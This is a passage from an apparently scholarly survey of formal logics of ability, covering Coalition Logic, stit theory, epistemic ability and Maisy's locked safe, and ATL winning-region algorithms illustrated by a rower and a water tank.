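Goranko and colleagues showed that the harder half of Pauly's claim is false. Their counterexample has one agent, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. According to the table, the agent can force every infinite set of numbers but no finite one. The empty coalition can force every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers.

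This table meets all five conditions. Superadditivity holds because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set. N-maximality holds because if the numbers outside X are not all but finitely many of the natural numbers, then X is infinite, so the agent can force it.

Yet no game form has this table. If there were only one agent, each of its actions would lead to a single outcome, such as 7, so the agent could force the set containing only 7. But the table allows no finite sets. The row for the empty coalition also fits no game form. In a game form, the smallest set this coalition forces is the set of all outcomes that some combination of actions produces. This row has no smallest set, because one can always leave out another number.

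In Pauly's proof, a coalition forces X by fixing a strategy for each member so that they all name X. This step makes no sense for the empty coalition, which has no members. His argument for the grand coalition relied on the same step, so it also failed.

Goranko and colleagues therefore added a condition and called the functions that meet it "truly playable". Any set that the grand coalition can force must contain an outcome that the coalition can force exactly. Equivalently, there must be a smallest set that the empty coalition forces. They proved that the truly playable functions are exactly the ones that come from game forms. In the repaired construction, the outcome is always one that the grand coalition can force exactly. Baston and Capretta's sketch needs this restriction even when there are finitely many outcomes, because otherwise the deciding agent might name an outcome that the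 table rules out.

With finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable. By superadditivity, the empty coalition can force the overlap of any two sets that it can force, so after finitely many overlaps it reaches a smallest set that it can force. The correction therefore makes no difference to the examples of the concerts, the coins or the tank. This may be why the original wording is still used. *Beyond Ability* (2026), for instance, repeats that playable functions are exactly the ones that games produce.

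One can also keep the infinite table by adding a player. The original agent names an infinite set, and the new player, the "decider", names a number. The outcome is that number if it is in the set, and otherwise the smallest number in the set. The original agent can now force exactly the infinite sets, as the table specifies. Goranko and colleagues prove that adding a decider works for any playable function, without changing the power of any original coalition except the empty one. On this reading, the agent's choice never determined the outcome by itself, and the table omitted whatever else helped determine it.

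### The axioms of Coalition Logic

Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, turned these conditions into a formal language for reasoning about power. Write ⟨C⟩A for "C can ensure A". It is true in a given state if C has a joint action after which A holds in the next state, whatever the others do. Ability here is alpha-effectivity over a single step. Besides the laws of ordinary propositional logic, the axioms are as follows, where N is the grand coalition and ∅ the empty one:

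| Axiom | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| monotonicity | ⟨C⟩(A and B) → ⟨C⟩A | whoever can ensure two things together can ensure the first |
| liveness | not ⟨C⟩(contradiction) | nobody can ensure the impossible |
| seriality | ⟨C⟩(logical truth) | every coalition has some joint action |
| independence | ⟨C⟩A and ⟨D⟩B → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(A and B), if C and D share no member | separate coalitions can combine what they can do |
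| maximality | not ⟨∅⟩(not A) → ⟨N⟩A | if A isn't ruled out, everyone together can ensure it |

One of the two rules of inference derives B from A and "if A then B". The other lets logically equivalent goals replace one another inside ⟨C⟩. Together these prove exactly the formulas that are true in all game forms.

The mistake about infinite tables doesn't affect this result. Any formula that is true in some model with a playable function is also true in some model with finitely many states, where every playable function is truly playable. So Coalition Logic cannot express the difference between the two. Goranko and colleagues extend it to do so by adding an operator for "there is an outcome satisfying A that everyone together can single out".

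Wang's list of axioms for the same logic omits monotonicity, which does not follow from the others. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c. Ann can force the set containing only a and the set of all three, but not the set containing just a and b. Ben alone and the empty coalition can each force only the set of all three, while Ann and Ben together can force any set except the empty one. All the listed axioms hold, but monotonicity fails because Ann can ensure a but not "a or b".

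Pauly showed that deciding whether a formula of Coalition Logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. He traced the difficulty to the agents' freedom to combine their strategies. Without that freedom, the problem would be NP-complete, which computer scientists generally expect to be easier.

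### Why "if A then B" and A do not give B

An agent may be able to ensure "if A then B" and able to ensure A without being able to ensure B, even though in ordinary logic "if A then B" and A together imply B.

The original tank controller with four settings is an example. Let A be "the level is normal" and let B be "the tank floods". The controller can ensure A by choosing "half". It can also ensure "if the level is normal, the tank floods" by choosing "drain", because the level is then never normal, which is enough to make the conditional true. But no setting ensures B. As with "and", ensuring A and ensuring the conditional require different settings.

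The inference does work in two situations. When "if A then B" holds whatever anyone does, an action that ensures A also ensures B. And when one coalition can ensure A and a separate coalition can ensure "if A then B", the two can act at the same time, so together they can ensure B.

### The logic of inability

Wang adds an operator for "C is unable to ensure A" to Coalition Logic. It adds no expressive power, since it is short for "not ⟨C⟩A" and one can replace it by that phrase wherever it occurs. Wang proves that the extended logic has no new theorems in the old language. The benefit is that laws about inability become easier to see and to compare:

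| Law | Holds? |
|---|---|
| If a group is unable to ensure A, so is every part of it. | yes |
| If a group is unable to ensure A, so is every larger group. | no |
| If two separate groups are each unable to ensure A, they are unable to ensure it together. | no |
| Everyone together is unable to ensure A exactly when not-A is bound to happen. | yes |
| A group is always unable to ensure A or unable to ensure not-A. | no |
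| If a group can ensure A, the others are unable to ensure it. | no |
| If a group is unable to ensure A, the others can ensure not-A. | no |

One countermodel refutes both the second and third laws. Suppose a safe opens only if two people turn their keys at the same moment. Neither can ensure that it opens, because the other may not turn their key, but together they can. So a group can sometimes ensure something that none of its members can ensure alone.

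The last law in the table is perhaps the easiest to believe by mistake. Wang refutes it with matching pennies, where Ann cannot ensure a match but Ben cannot ensure a mismatch either. Ben has a reply to each of Ann's actions that prevents a match, but the reply may differ from one action to the next. To ensure a mismatch, he would need a single action that prevents a match whatever Ann does. In the terms used above, if C cannot ensure A, the others are beta-effective for not-A but may not be alpha-effective for it. The converse does hold, so C cannot ensure A if the others can ensure not-A.

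Wang suggests using the operator to state safety requirements for AI systems, such as "the system is unable to ensure harm", but warns that some combination of actions may still cause harm. The requirement is weak because a system in Ann's position meets it even though everyone else is unable to ensure that no harm occurs. A designer who wants people to be able to stop the harm has to require that they can ensure that no harm occurs, which does not follow from the system's inability to ensure harm.

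### Dropping three assumptions

Coalition Logic makes the three assumptions that a completed table carries. Li and Ju developed their minimal coalition logic because they think each of them is sometimes false:

- Seriality: when someone has won a game of rock-paper-scissors, the game is over and the players have no moves left.
- Independence: two people are in a room with one chair. Either of them can sit on it, but they can't both do so at the same time.
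- Determinism: two people each throw a die, and the higher number wins. Both have done all they can do by throwing, and who wins is still open.

Each assumption can also fail without the others. In a small game from *The Lattice of Coalition Logics between MCL and CL* (2026), two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, the game may move to either of two states, while the other three combinations all lead to a single third state. Both agents always have actions and every pair of actions can be taken together, so only determinism fails. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025) sets out the eight logics that result from keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions.

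The minimal logic drops all three. It has no axiom that every coalition can ensure a logical truth, since a coalition with no available actions ensures nothing, and no axiom that separate coalitions can combine their powers. It also lacks the principle that if a coalition can ensure "A or B", then either it can ensure A or everyone together can ensure B. That principle depends on determinism. Suppose the coalition's action guarantees "A or B" but not A. Then some full combination of actions that includes it can lead to B, and everyone together can ensure B by choosing that combination, provided it has no other possible result. Three laws remain. If A leads to B whatever anyone does, a coalition that can ensure A can ensure B. A coalition can ensure whatever any part of it can, and no coalition can ensure a contradiction.

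A defender of Coalition Logic can redescribe the awkward cases in the ways already mentioned. Li and Ju accept that a finished game could be a state where the only move is to do nothing. They object to treating actions as attempts, because people can always try things at the same time. Every combination would then be available, and "they can't both sit" would lose its meaning. They also find it strange to say that nature helped when two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks. This last objection matters little for questions about ensuring, where "nature" is only a label for the extra columns. Cases where independence fails are harder to redescribe, and Li and Ju could not think of a natural way to imitate them within Coalition Logic.

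Giving up independence also changes what an ability claim means. Li and Ju retell the story of Adam and Bob, who are in a laboratory with a single gas mask. Whoever wears it will survive, and the other may die. In the minimal logic, each can ensure his own survival, but together they cannot ensure that both survive. Adam and Bob cannot both take the mask, so Adam's row in the table has no entry for the case in which Bob takes it. "Adam can ensure that he survives" therefore means that if he gets the mask, he survives whatever else happens, and no longer that he survives whatever Bob does.

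## Is an agent able to do what it could only do by luck?

A novice throws a dart and hits the bull's-eye. The hit was possible, since it happened, but most people would hesitate to call the novice able to hit the bull's-eye. Kenny (1976), in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities*, denied that ability is a kind of possibility. Logicians call something possible if it holds in at least one possible world, meaning one complete way things might be. Two laws follow:

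- Whatever is true is possible, because the actual world is one of the possible ones.
- If "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible, because a world where "A or B" holds is a world where A holds or a world where B holds.

Ability seems to violate both laws. The novice's throw is a counterexample to the first. For the second, Kenny imagined someone drawing from a face-down pack of cards. She can draw a card that is red or black, since every card is one or the other, but she can't draw a red card on request, or a black one.

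Ordinary speech is less clear about luck than these examples suggest. Santorio observes in *Ability modals as causal modals* that we can say of a first-time player "Ava can hit the bull's eye on this throw", adding that beginners are sometimes lucky, but that "Ava is able to" sounds wrong there. It also sounds odd to say that someone was unable to do what she has just done. Yet if success always proved ability, the person with the cards would already be able to draw a red card or able to draw a black one, and nobody could tell which until she turned the card over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports a distinction by the philosopher Alfred Mele that eases this conflict. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a "simple" sense, but not in an "intentional" sense, which requires some control over the result. The intentional sense is the relevant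 one for ensuring, because a guarantee requires control.

### Brown's repair

Brown (1988), in *On the logic of ability*, kept possible worlds but grouped them by choice. Each choice open to the agent has a group containing all the ways things may go if the agent makes it. The agent can bring about A if, in at least one group, A is true in every world. Logicians write ◇ for "in at least one" and □ for "in every", so "can" becomes ◇□.

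This version of "can" obeys neither of the two laws. The world where the novice hits the bull's-eye belongs to a group that also contains misses. And if drawing a card leads to red in some worlds of a group and black in the others, "red or black" is true in every world of the group, but neither red nor black comes up in all of them. The definition has the same form as that of ensuring, with a group of worlds in place of a row.

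Applied strictly, the repair excludes the expert too, because experts sometimes miss. *Week 2*, a seminar handout (Mandelkern 2024), quotes Brown's description of the ability to hit the bull's-eye: "my success is (at least) reliable and (perhaps) reproducible". Reliable success need not be certain. One could leave out the worlds where a gust of wind or a twitch spoils the throw, or lower the standard. Romy Jaster lowers the standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On a simplified version of her view, an agent is able to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

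A threshold separates experts from novices, but it breaks a useful law that holds on Brown's definition: a single choice that secures each of two results also secures both together. Suppose a throw hits the bull's-eye in 90% of the relevant situations and wins the match in 90% of them, but does both in only 80%. If the threshold is 85%, the throw secures each result but not both together.

### Seeing to it that

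Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed stit ("seeing to it that") logic, which combines Brown's pattern with a model of time as a tree of moments. Each moment has one past but may have many futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories passing through that moment into groups called choice cells. By acting, the agent narrows the possible histories to those in one cell.

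EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of slides from a summer school on agent systems, draws such a tree for a scene from *Moby Dick*. At the lowest moment, Ishmael stands on the wharf beside a whaling ship, and eight histories lie ahead. If he goes aboard, the future is one of histories 1 to 4, and if he stays on the wharf, it is one of histories 5 to 8. Each cell leads up to a later moment where Ishmael and his friend Queequeg choose at the same time. The later moment on the wharf looks like this:

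| | Queequeg knocks Ishmael out and drags him aboard | Queequeg does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ishmael stays by | history 5: aboard | history 6: ashore |
| Ishmael walks away | history 7: aboard | history 8: ashore |

Ishmael's cells here are the rows, and Queequeg's are the columns. The models meet two conditions. First, every combination of choices must contain at least one history, so neither man can rule out a choice by the other at the same moment. Second, nobody can choose between histories that have not yet separated. At the lowest moment, for example, Ishmael cannot choose history 6 over history 5, because the two separate only later.

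The simplest operator is named after the logician Brian Chellas. It says that an agent sees to it that A on a given history if A holds on every history in the cell the agent chooses there. On history 5, Queequeg sees to it that Ishmael will be aboard, because Queequeg's cell contains histories 5 and 7 and Ishmael ends up aboard on both. Ishmael doesn't see to it, because his cell also contains history 6, on which he doesn't end up aboard.

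An agent also sees to it, in the Chellas sense, that anything already settled is true. If it is raining whatever anyone does, everyone sees to it that it is raining. The deliberative operator avoids this by adding a condition that A must be false on at least one history through the moment. *Session 9*, a set of lecture notes, shows that under this condition, seeing to two things together no longer implies seeing to each of them. Suppose the rain is settled and you open your umbrella, which you could have left shut. You deliberatively see to it that it is raining and your umbrella is open, since that might have been false. But you don't deliberatively see to it that it is raining, because that is true whatever you do.

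In 1995 John Horty and Belnap proposed that an agent is able to see to it that A if it is possible that the agent sees to it that A. This is written ◇[stit]A, where ◇ means "on some history through this moment". With the Chellas operator, this formula is true when at least one of the agent's cells lies wholly inside A, which again matches the definition of ensuring. At the lowest moment, Ishmael is able to see to it that he ends up aboard, by boarding. He isn't able to see to it that he ends up ashore, because Queequeg may drag him onto the ship. If Queequeg happens to leave him alone, Ishmael stays ashore even though he wasn't able to ensure it, just as the novice hits the bull's-eye without being able to ensure that.

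With the deliberative operator, an agent that is able to act is also able to refrain. An agent refrains from seeing to it that A if it doesn't see to it but could have. If one of its cells guarantees A and A fails on some history, the cell containing that history doesn't guarantee A, so the agent refrains by choosing that cell. The lecture notes state as a theorem that refraining in this sense is equivalent to an action, that of deliberatively seeing to it that one does not see to it that A.

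However, refraining is weaker than preventing. Suppose the water tank's valve has only the settings "half" and "open". The controller ensures a normal level if it chooses "half". It refrains from ensuring one if it chooses "open", but the level will still be normal if the pump is off. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) distinguishes the two. Its notion of control requires one choice that guarantees A and another that guarantees not-A, so the controller has the deliberative ability to produce a normal level but not control over it.

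### The locked safe

Stit ability gives the right result for darts, because how the dart flies is still open when the novice chooses to throw. It gives the wrong result for Kenny's cards, because the shuffle is over before the person draws and each position in the pack already holds a definite card. She can reach for any position, so one of her choices leads to a red card on every history, and another leads to a black card. On this model, she is therefore able to draw a card of either colour.

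Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2020), in *Doing Without Action Types*, accept that in one sense an agent is able to do what she could only do by luck. An agent facing a pack of 52 cards has the *causal* ability to pick the queen of diamonds, since picking that card is one of the things she can do. But she lacks the *epistemic* ability, which requires knowing which of her actions would pick that card.

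A locked safe separates the two more sharply. In Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, Maisy wants to open a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. She doesn't know the combination, but nothing stops her from dialling those ten digits. Three claims about her are easy to confuse:

- Some action of hers would open the safe, given how it is in fact set.
- She knows that some action works: in every situation she can't rule out, there is an action that opens the safe.
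- She knows of some action that it works: there is an action that opens the safe in every situation she can't rule out.

The first two claims are true of Maisy, and the third is false. The second and third contain the same quantifiers in a different order. They differ in the same way as beta-effectivity and alpha-effectivity, with the unknown combination taking the place of the other players. If someone reads her the combination, the third claim also becomes true, even though the safe and her physical abilities are the same as before.

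### Uniform policies

A policy is uniform if it selects the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. "Dial whatever the combination is" would always open the safe, but it isn't uniform for Maisy because it requires different digits in situations she cannot tell apart. Each of her uniform policies dials one fixed number, so none of them works for every combination.

The tank controller whose only settings are "open" and "shut" is in the same position when it cannot see the pump. Its only uniform policies are "always open" and "always shut", and neither ensures a normal level. If it can see the pump before acting, the policy "shut if the pump is on, open if it is off" is also uniform, and it ensures a normal level.

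Partial observation falls between these cases. Suppose a sensor detects only whether the pump has electric power. A pump without power is off, but a pump with power may be running or may have broken down. Three situations and two settings give eight policies, but only four are uniform, because a uniform policy must use the same setting for a running pump and a broken one. The best uniform policy is "shut if there is power, open if there is none". It fails only when the pump has broken down, but that is enough to rule out a guarantee. When the sensor shows no power, however, the controller knows that "open" will work.

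Better observation never reduces what an agent can ensure, since every policy that was uniform before remains uniform. In Cartesian frames, an agent can observe a fact if it can make its action depend on that fact. Over many moves, searching for a uniform policy can take far more computation than searching for one that need not be uniform.

The tables for the tank already included this requirement, since one row had to work for every state of the pump, whether that state was undecided or settled but hidden from the agent. In stit logic, the branches of the tree show only what is undecided, so what is hidden must be represented separately.

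### Do agents need types of action?

The usual treatment links the situations that an agent cannot tell apart and counts it as knowing whatever holds in all of them. John Horty and Eric Pacuit argued in 2017 that this is not enough. Duijf and colleagues set out their main example. One player places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and a second player then bets on which side is up. In one version the second player can see the coin, and in the other the coin is hidden. The bettor should count as able to win only when the coin is visible. But neither of the obvious ways to combine knowledge with stit ability gives that result:

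| Claim about the bettor | Coin visible | Coin hidden |
|---|---|---|
| it is possible that it sees to it that it wins | true | true |
| it knows that this is possible | true | true |
| it is possible that it knows that it is seeing to it that it wins | false | false |
| it is able, in the epistemic sense, to win | should be true | should be false |

The third claim fails even when the coin is in full view, because these models assume that the bettor knows only what was settled before it chose. The bettor therefore can't tell the history where it bets heads from the one where it bets tails, so it never knows that it is making the winning bet.

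Horty and Pacuit added action types to the models. An action token is a particular performance, such as opening a bedroom window at eight on Monday morning, and a type is a repeatable kind, such as opening a window. Betting heads on a coin that shows heads and betting heads on a coin that shows tails are different tokens, because they take place at different moments, but they carry the same type label. An agent has the epistemic ability to bring about A if it has an action type that leads to A at every moment it cannot tell from the present one. An agent who sees that the coin shows heads therefore has the epistemic ability to win, by betting heads, but loses that ability if the coin is hidden, because neither bet wins at all the moments the agent cannot tell apart. The definition also requires that the agent have the same types at all those moments.

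Duijf and colleagues reply that the assumption about knowledge caused the problem. If an agent cannot tell apart any of the histories through a moment, it knows nothing about its own action while performing it. They drop the assumption and link two moment-and-history pairs only if the agent could not tell the moments apart before acting and performs the same type of action in both. When the bettor can see the coin and bets heads on heads, that pair is linked to no other, so the bettor knows it is winning. When the coin is hidden, the pair is linked to the one where it bets heads on tails, so it doesn't know. The table's third claim, ◇K[stit]A with K for "knows", now gives the right answer in both versions.

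They prove that the two methods agree more generally. For any of Horty and Pacuit's models in which ignorance concerns whole moments, and any A that does not mention knowledge, the agent has epistemic ability for A by the labels exactly when ◇K[stit]A holds in the converted model. The new formula uses only standard operators, which makes it easier to axiomatise. It may also extend more easily to groups, since logicians already have several notions of group knowledge, but nobody has said what a group's basic action types would be. Whether the labelled models can reproduce every analysis that the unlabelled ones allow is still open.

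The conversion uses the labels to decide which pairs to link, so the proof does not show that one can avoid grouping actions altogether. But the reply is right that the labels have a weakness. Suppose we label the bets "right" and "wrong" instead of "heads" and "tails". Both types are available however the coin lies, and "right" always wins, so a player who can't see the coin counts as able to win. Duijf and colleagues object that labels only seem informative unless someone explains why certain actions should share one. In their own models, they replace the label with a question that is easier to answer, whether the agent can tell, while acting, that it is doing one thing and not another. For example, a player who can't see the coin can tell that it is betting heads but can't tell whether that bet is right.

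A further assumption is that agents know what actions they have. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) expresses it as ◇KA → K◇A, meaning that if it is possible for the agent to know A, the agent knows that A is possible. For example, an agent that could knowingly open the safe knows that the safe can be opened. This law would fail for Koon's investor if an unseen imp could take away one of his actions, but Hedden's requirement that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options would prevent that failure. Duijf and colleagues leave open whether their formula still captures ability when agents are unsure which actions they have.

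### Knowing how

In everyday terms, Maisy doesn't know how to open the safe. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. Gilbert Ryle is the best-known source of the view that it is. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way, that it is a way for one to do it. The words "of some way" have to come first because the knowledge must be about a particular way. Maisy knows that some way of dialling opens the safe, but she doesn't know of any particular way that it does.

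On this view, a person can still know how to do something after losing the ability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a retired ski instructor who is too frail to ski but can still teach others. Similarly, a clerk who remembers the combination while travelling abroad knows how to open the safe, but can't reach the keypad and so can't ensure that the safe opens.

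Logics of knowing how usually make this access part of the definition. In one common version, an agent knows how to reach a goal from some starting condition if there is a single plan that can be carried out from every situation meeting the condition and that always reaches the goal. Such a plan is a uniform policy with several steps. By this definition, Maisy knows how to open the safe if the keypad never locks and she has unlimited time, because "try every combination in turn until it opens" is such a plan. Ten digits allow ten billion combinations, so the plan could take almost 1,600 years at five seconds each. If the safe locks for good after three wrong attempts, she doesn't know how to open it.

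### Can Maisy open the safe?

Suppose Maisy has one attempt. The accounts then divide as follows:

| Meaning of "Maisy can open the safe" | Verdict | A change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| she opens it in some possible world | yes | the keypad is dead |
| she would open it if she tried | no | the right number is the first she would think of |
| some choice of hers opens it, as it is now set (stit ability) | yes | the keypad is dead |
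| she knows that some choice opens it | yes | she suspects that the keypad is dead |
| she knows of some choice that it opens it | no | someone tells her the combination |

The analysis in the second row, which G. E. Moore proposed in 1912, shows most clearly why luck is a problem. It implies that Maisy is able to open the safe if she would happen to try 448-961-5237 first, even though she would be guessing.

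Schwarz thinks "can" has both a weaker and a stronger reading. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because something she can do amounts to opening it. She can't open it "transparently", which roughly requires being able to open it just by deciding to. Sometimes the weaker reading is the natural one. When we say Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, we don't mean he can choose to finish in exactly that time.

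What someone ought to do depends on the stronger reading. Schwarz argues that even if opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, Maisy isn't obliged to open it, since it would be pointless to advise her to. It would be reasonable, though, to advise her to dial 448-961-5237. A puzzle that Broersen and Ramírez Abarca take from Horty and Pacuit shows what goes wrong if we use the weaker reading. A bettor gets €10 for calling a hidden coin correctly, nothing for calling it wrongly, and €5 for not betting. Whichever way the coin lies, one of the two bets is the best action available. On the older stit account of "ought", the bettor therefore knows that it ought to gamble, although it doesn't know which bet to place. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca instead compare actions across all the situations that the bettor can't tell apart. Each bet is then better than abstaining in one situation and worse in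 the other, so it no longer follows that the bettor ought to gamble.

The safe's owner, by contrast, wants to know whether the contents could go missing, and a thief can take them whether he opens the safe by luck or by knowledge. Knowing that Maisy cannot ensure that the safe opens is therefore little comfort by itself. The low chance of a correct guess, about one in ten billion for a single random attempt, protects the owner.

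Even the stronger reading differs slightly from ensuring. Schwarz describes Dotty, who is in a room with one unlocked door that she wrongly believes to be locked. He thinks she plainly can open it. Since she doesn't know that deciding to open the door would work, his definition requires her to know only that the decision would work *provided that* opening the door is within her control. In a table, this means deleting the columns where every row fails and then looking for a row that succeeds in all the others. For Dotty, the "locked" column is deleted and "open the door" succeeds in the remaining one. For Maisy, no column is deleted, because every possible combination has a row that opens the safe, but no single row works for all of them.

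If only one of Dotty's three doors is unlocked, and trying a wrong door locks the right one, then like Maisy, she can leave only by luck. The definition of ensuring has no such proviso. As long as "locked" is one of the columns, Dotty cannot ensure that she gets out, even if there is only one door. She can ensure only that if the door is unlocked, she gets out.

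## What can an agent ensure over many moves?

A controller that can keep a tank's level normal for the next minute may not be able to keep it normal all year. With many moves, the agent can respond to what has happened so far, but the environment also has more chances to disrupt the result. The definition of ensuring still applies if policies replace single actions and whole sequences of states replace single outcomes.

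### Games with many steps

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out the model that most later work uses, the concurrent game structure. It consists of:

- a finite set of states, each with a list of the facts that are true in it
- a set of agents
- at least one available action for each agent in each state
- a rule that gives exactly one next state for every combination of the agents' actions.

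Each state therefore has its own game form, whose outcome is the next state, where the agents act again. A path is an endless sequence of states that can arise in this way.

Suppose a woman is rowing on a river that runs from a jetty through a pool, a bend and some rapids to a waterfall. Each minute she either rows upstream or drifts, and there is either no wind or a headwind. The current gets stronger downstream, so a headwind sets her back more there.

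| Where she is | Rows, calm | Rows, headwind | Drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| jetty | jetty | jetty | pool |
| pool | jetty | pool | bend |
| bend | pool | rapids | rapids |
| rapids | bend | falls | falls |
| falls | falls | falls | falls |

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is a formal language for what coalitions can ensure in such a structure. Its main formulas combine a coalition C with a goal:

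| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X A | C can ensure that A holds after the next move |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F A | C can ensure that A holds sooner or later |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G A | C can ensure that A holds now and always |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(A U B) | C can ensure that B holds sooner or later, and that A holds until then |

Each formula is true in a state if the members of C have policies that, if followed, make the goal hold on every possible path from that state, whatever the agents outside C do. A policy may depend on the whole sequence of states so far. The formula with X expresses the one-move power of coalition logic.

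Knowing which paths are possible isn't enough to tell what an agent can ensure. Alur and colleagues describe a program that controls a variable x, which can change from false to true but not back, and an environment that controls a variable y. In one version, the environment must set y independently of the program's current choice. In the other, it can make y depend on the new value of x. Both versions allow the same paths, but if x and y both start false, the environment can keep them equal forever only in the second.

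### Reaching a goal and staying safe

An agent achieves a goal with F, such as reaching the bend, after finitely many moves or not at all. It can fail a goal with G, such as never going over the falls, after finitely many moves, but no finite number of moves is enough to achieve it. Safety is easier to ensure in some games because the agent can stay safe without making progress.

*State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games* (Goranko and Jamroga, 2012) gives an example with a token on a triangular board. At each step, two players each push or wait. Player 1 pushes right and player 2 pushes left, so the token moves only if exactly one of them pushes. Neither can force the token to a particular new position, but each can keep it off any one such position forever. For example, to keep it off the position to its right, player 1 waits, and the token stays or moves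 left. If it moves left, the position to avoid is now on its left, so she pushes, and the token stays or moves right.

When agents take turns, if one side cannot ensure a goal, the other can prevent it. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a train that asks a controller for permission to pass a gate. The controller can grant, refuse or delay the request, and a train with permission can enter or turn back. The train cannot ensure that it enters, because the controller can keep it out forever by refusing every request. However, the controller cannot make the train enter. When agents move simultaneously, one side may be unable to ensure a goal even though the other cannot prevent it, as in matching pennies.

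A fairness assumption can give the train its guarantee by ruling out some endless paths. Suppose the controller must grant requests infinitely often if the train makes them infinitely often. The train can then ensure that it enters by asking again after each refusal. Assuming only that the controller eventually answers every request is not enough, because the controller could refuse each one.

### Computing a winning region

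A coalition's winning region for a goal is the set of states from which it has a policy that guarantees the goal. Alur and colleagues find this region by repeating a one-move calculation. Given a coalition C and a set of states R, the calculation gives Pre(C, R), the set of states from which C has a joint action that puts the next state in R whatever the others do.

To find where C can ensure that it reaches a target:

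1. Start with the target states.
2. Add every state in Pre(C, R), where R is the set found so far.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

To find where C can ensure that it stays in a safe set forever:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Remove every state that is not in Pre(C, R), where R is the set that remains.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The two calculations for the rower look like this:

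| Round | Reach the bend | Never go over the falls |
|---|---|---|
| start | bend | jetty, pool, bend, rapids |
| 1 | add the pool | remove the rapids |
| 2 | add the jetty | remove the bend |
| 3 | no change | no change |
| winning region | jetty, pool, bend | jetty, pool |

When the goal is to reach the bend, round 1 adds the pool because drifting from there always leads to the bend. Round 2 adds the jetty because drifting from there leads to the pool. No round adds the rapids, because a headwind there takes the boat over the falls even if she rows.

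For safety, round 1 removes the rapids, because either action there may take her over the falls. The bend survives round 1, since neither action there leads straight to the falls. Round 2 removes it, because with the rapids gone, both actions may lead out of the remaining set. The pool stays, because rowing there leads only to the jetty or back to the pool.

The policy for reaching is built by recording the action that got each state added. Here, that action is drifting, both at the jetty and in the pool. Staying inside the winning region isn't enough for reaching, because she could do that by sitting at the jetty forever. For safety, any action that keeps her in the region will do, so she may row or drift at the jetty but must row in the pool.

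Now suppose she is in the pool and wants to reach the jetty. The calculation starts with the jetty and adds nothing, because a headwind may keep her in the pool however long she rows. So she can ensure that she never goes over the falls, but not that she reaches the jetty.

Each round except the last adds or removes at least one state, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of states. When one ability formula contains another, the algorithm computes the inner formula's winning region first and then treats it as an ordinary fact about states.

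### Controlled invariant sets

Control theorists use the same safety calculation. Suppose a system's next state is f(x, u, w), where x is its present state, u is the controller's input and w is a disturbance. A set S is controlled invariant if

for every x in S there is an allowed u such that, for every possible w, f(x, u, w) is in S.

A controlled invariant set is a set of states in which a controller can keep the system forever, provided the system starts there. The winning region for safety is the largest controlled invariant set inside the safe states. Supervisory control is the problem of finding a controller that keeps a finite machine within safe states. Alur and colleagues point out that this is the problem of making ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G safe true.

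With continuous quantities, the calculation may never stop. Suppose an error x doubles every second, while a controller adds a correction u between −3 and 3 and a disturbance adds w between −1 and 1. The next error is then 2x + u + w, and it must stay between −5 and 5. Successive rounds of the calculation shrink this range to ±3.5, ±2.75 and ±2.375, each halving the remaining distance to ±2 without ever reaching it. The largest controlled invariant set is the range from −2 to 2. At its edges, the controller's full correction is just enough to offset the doubling and the worst disturbance. An engineer can check this range directly, even though the repeated calculation never reaches it.

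### When memory matters

The rower's policies depend only on where she is. Alur and colleagues note that policies based only on the current state are enough for every ATL goal when the agents can see the whole state. An agent that can win from a state can do so without remembering how it got there.

The richer logic ATL\* allows several conditions on the same path. At the jetty, ⟨⟨rower⟩⟩F bend and ⟨⟨rower⟩⟩G not falls are both true, but under different policies. The ATL\* formula ⟨⟨rower⟩⟩(F bend and G not falls) requires one policy to achieve both. It is false because once the rower reaches the bend, she may be swept over the falls.

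Goals like this can require memory. Suppose a courier in a hall must visit both a left office and a right office, and each office leads only back to the hall. A policy without memory always picks the same door in the hall, so she never visits the other office. In a finite structure, a limited memory is always enough for ATL\* goals if the agents see the whole state. The courier needs to remember only which offices she has visited.

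If the agent sees only part of the state, memory can matter even when the goal is just to reach a particular state. For example, Maisy plans to try every combination of her safe in turn. If the keypad looks the same after every failure, a policy without memory enters the same combination every time.

### Why some questions are much harder

The difficulty of finding out what a coalition can ensure depends on the goal and on what the agents see and remember. The table assumes that the input lists every state and transition:

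| Logic | What agents see | Memory | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | everything | makes no difference | polynomial time |
| ATL\* | everything | full | complete for doubly exponential time |
| ATL | part | none | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ATL\* | part | none | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | part | full | undecidable in general |

The time needed to check an ATL formula with full information grows in proportion to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The number of transitions can be large, because ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions in every state.

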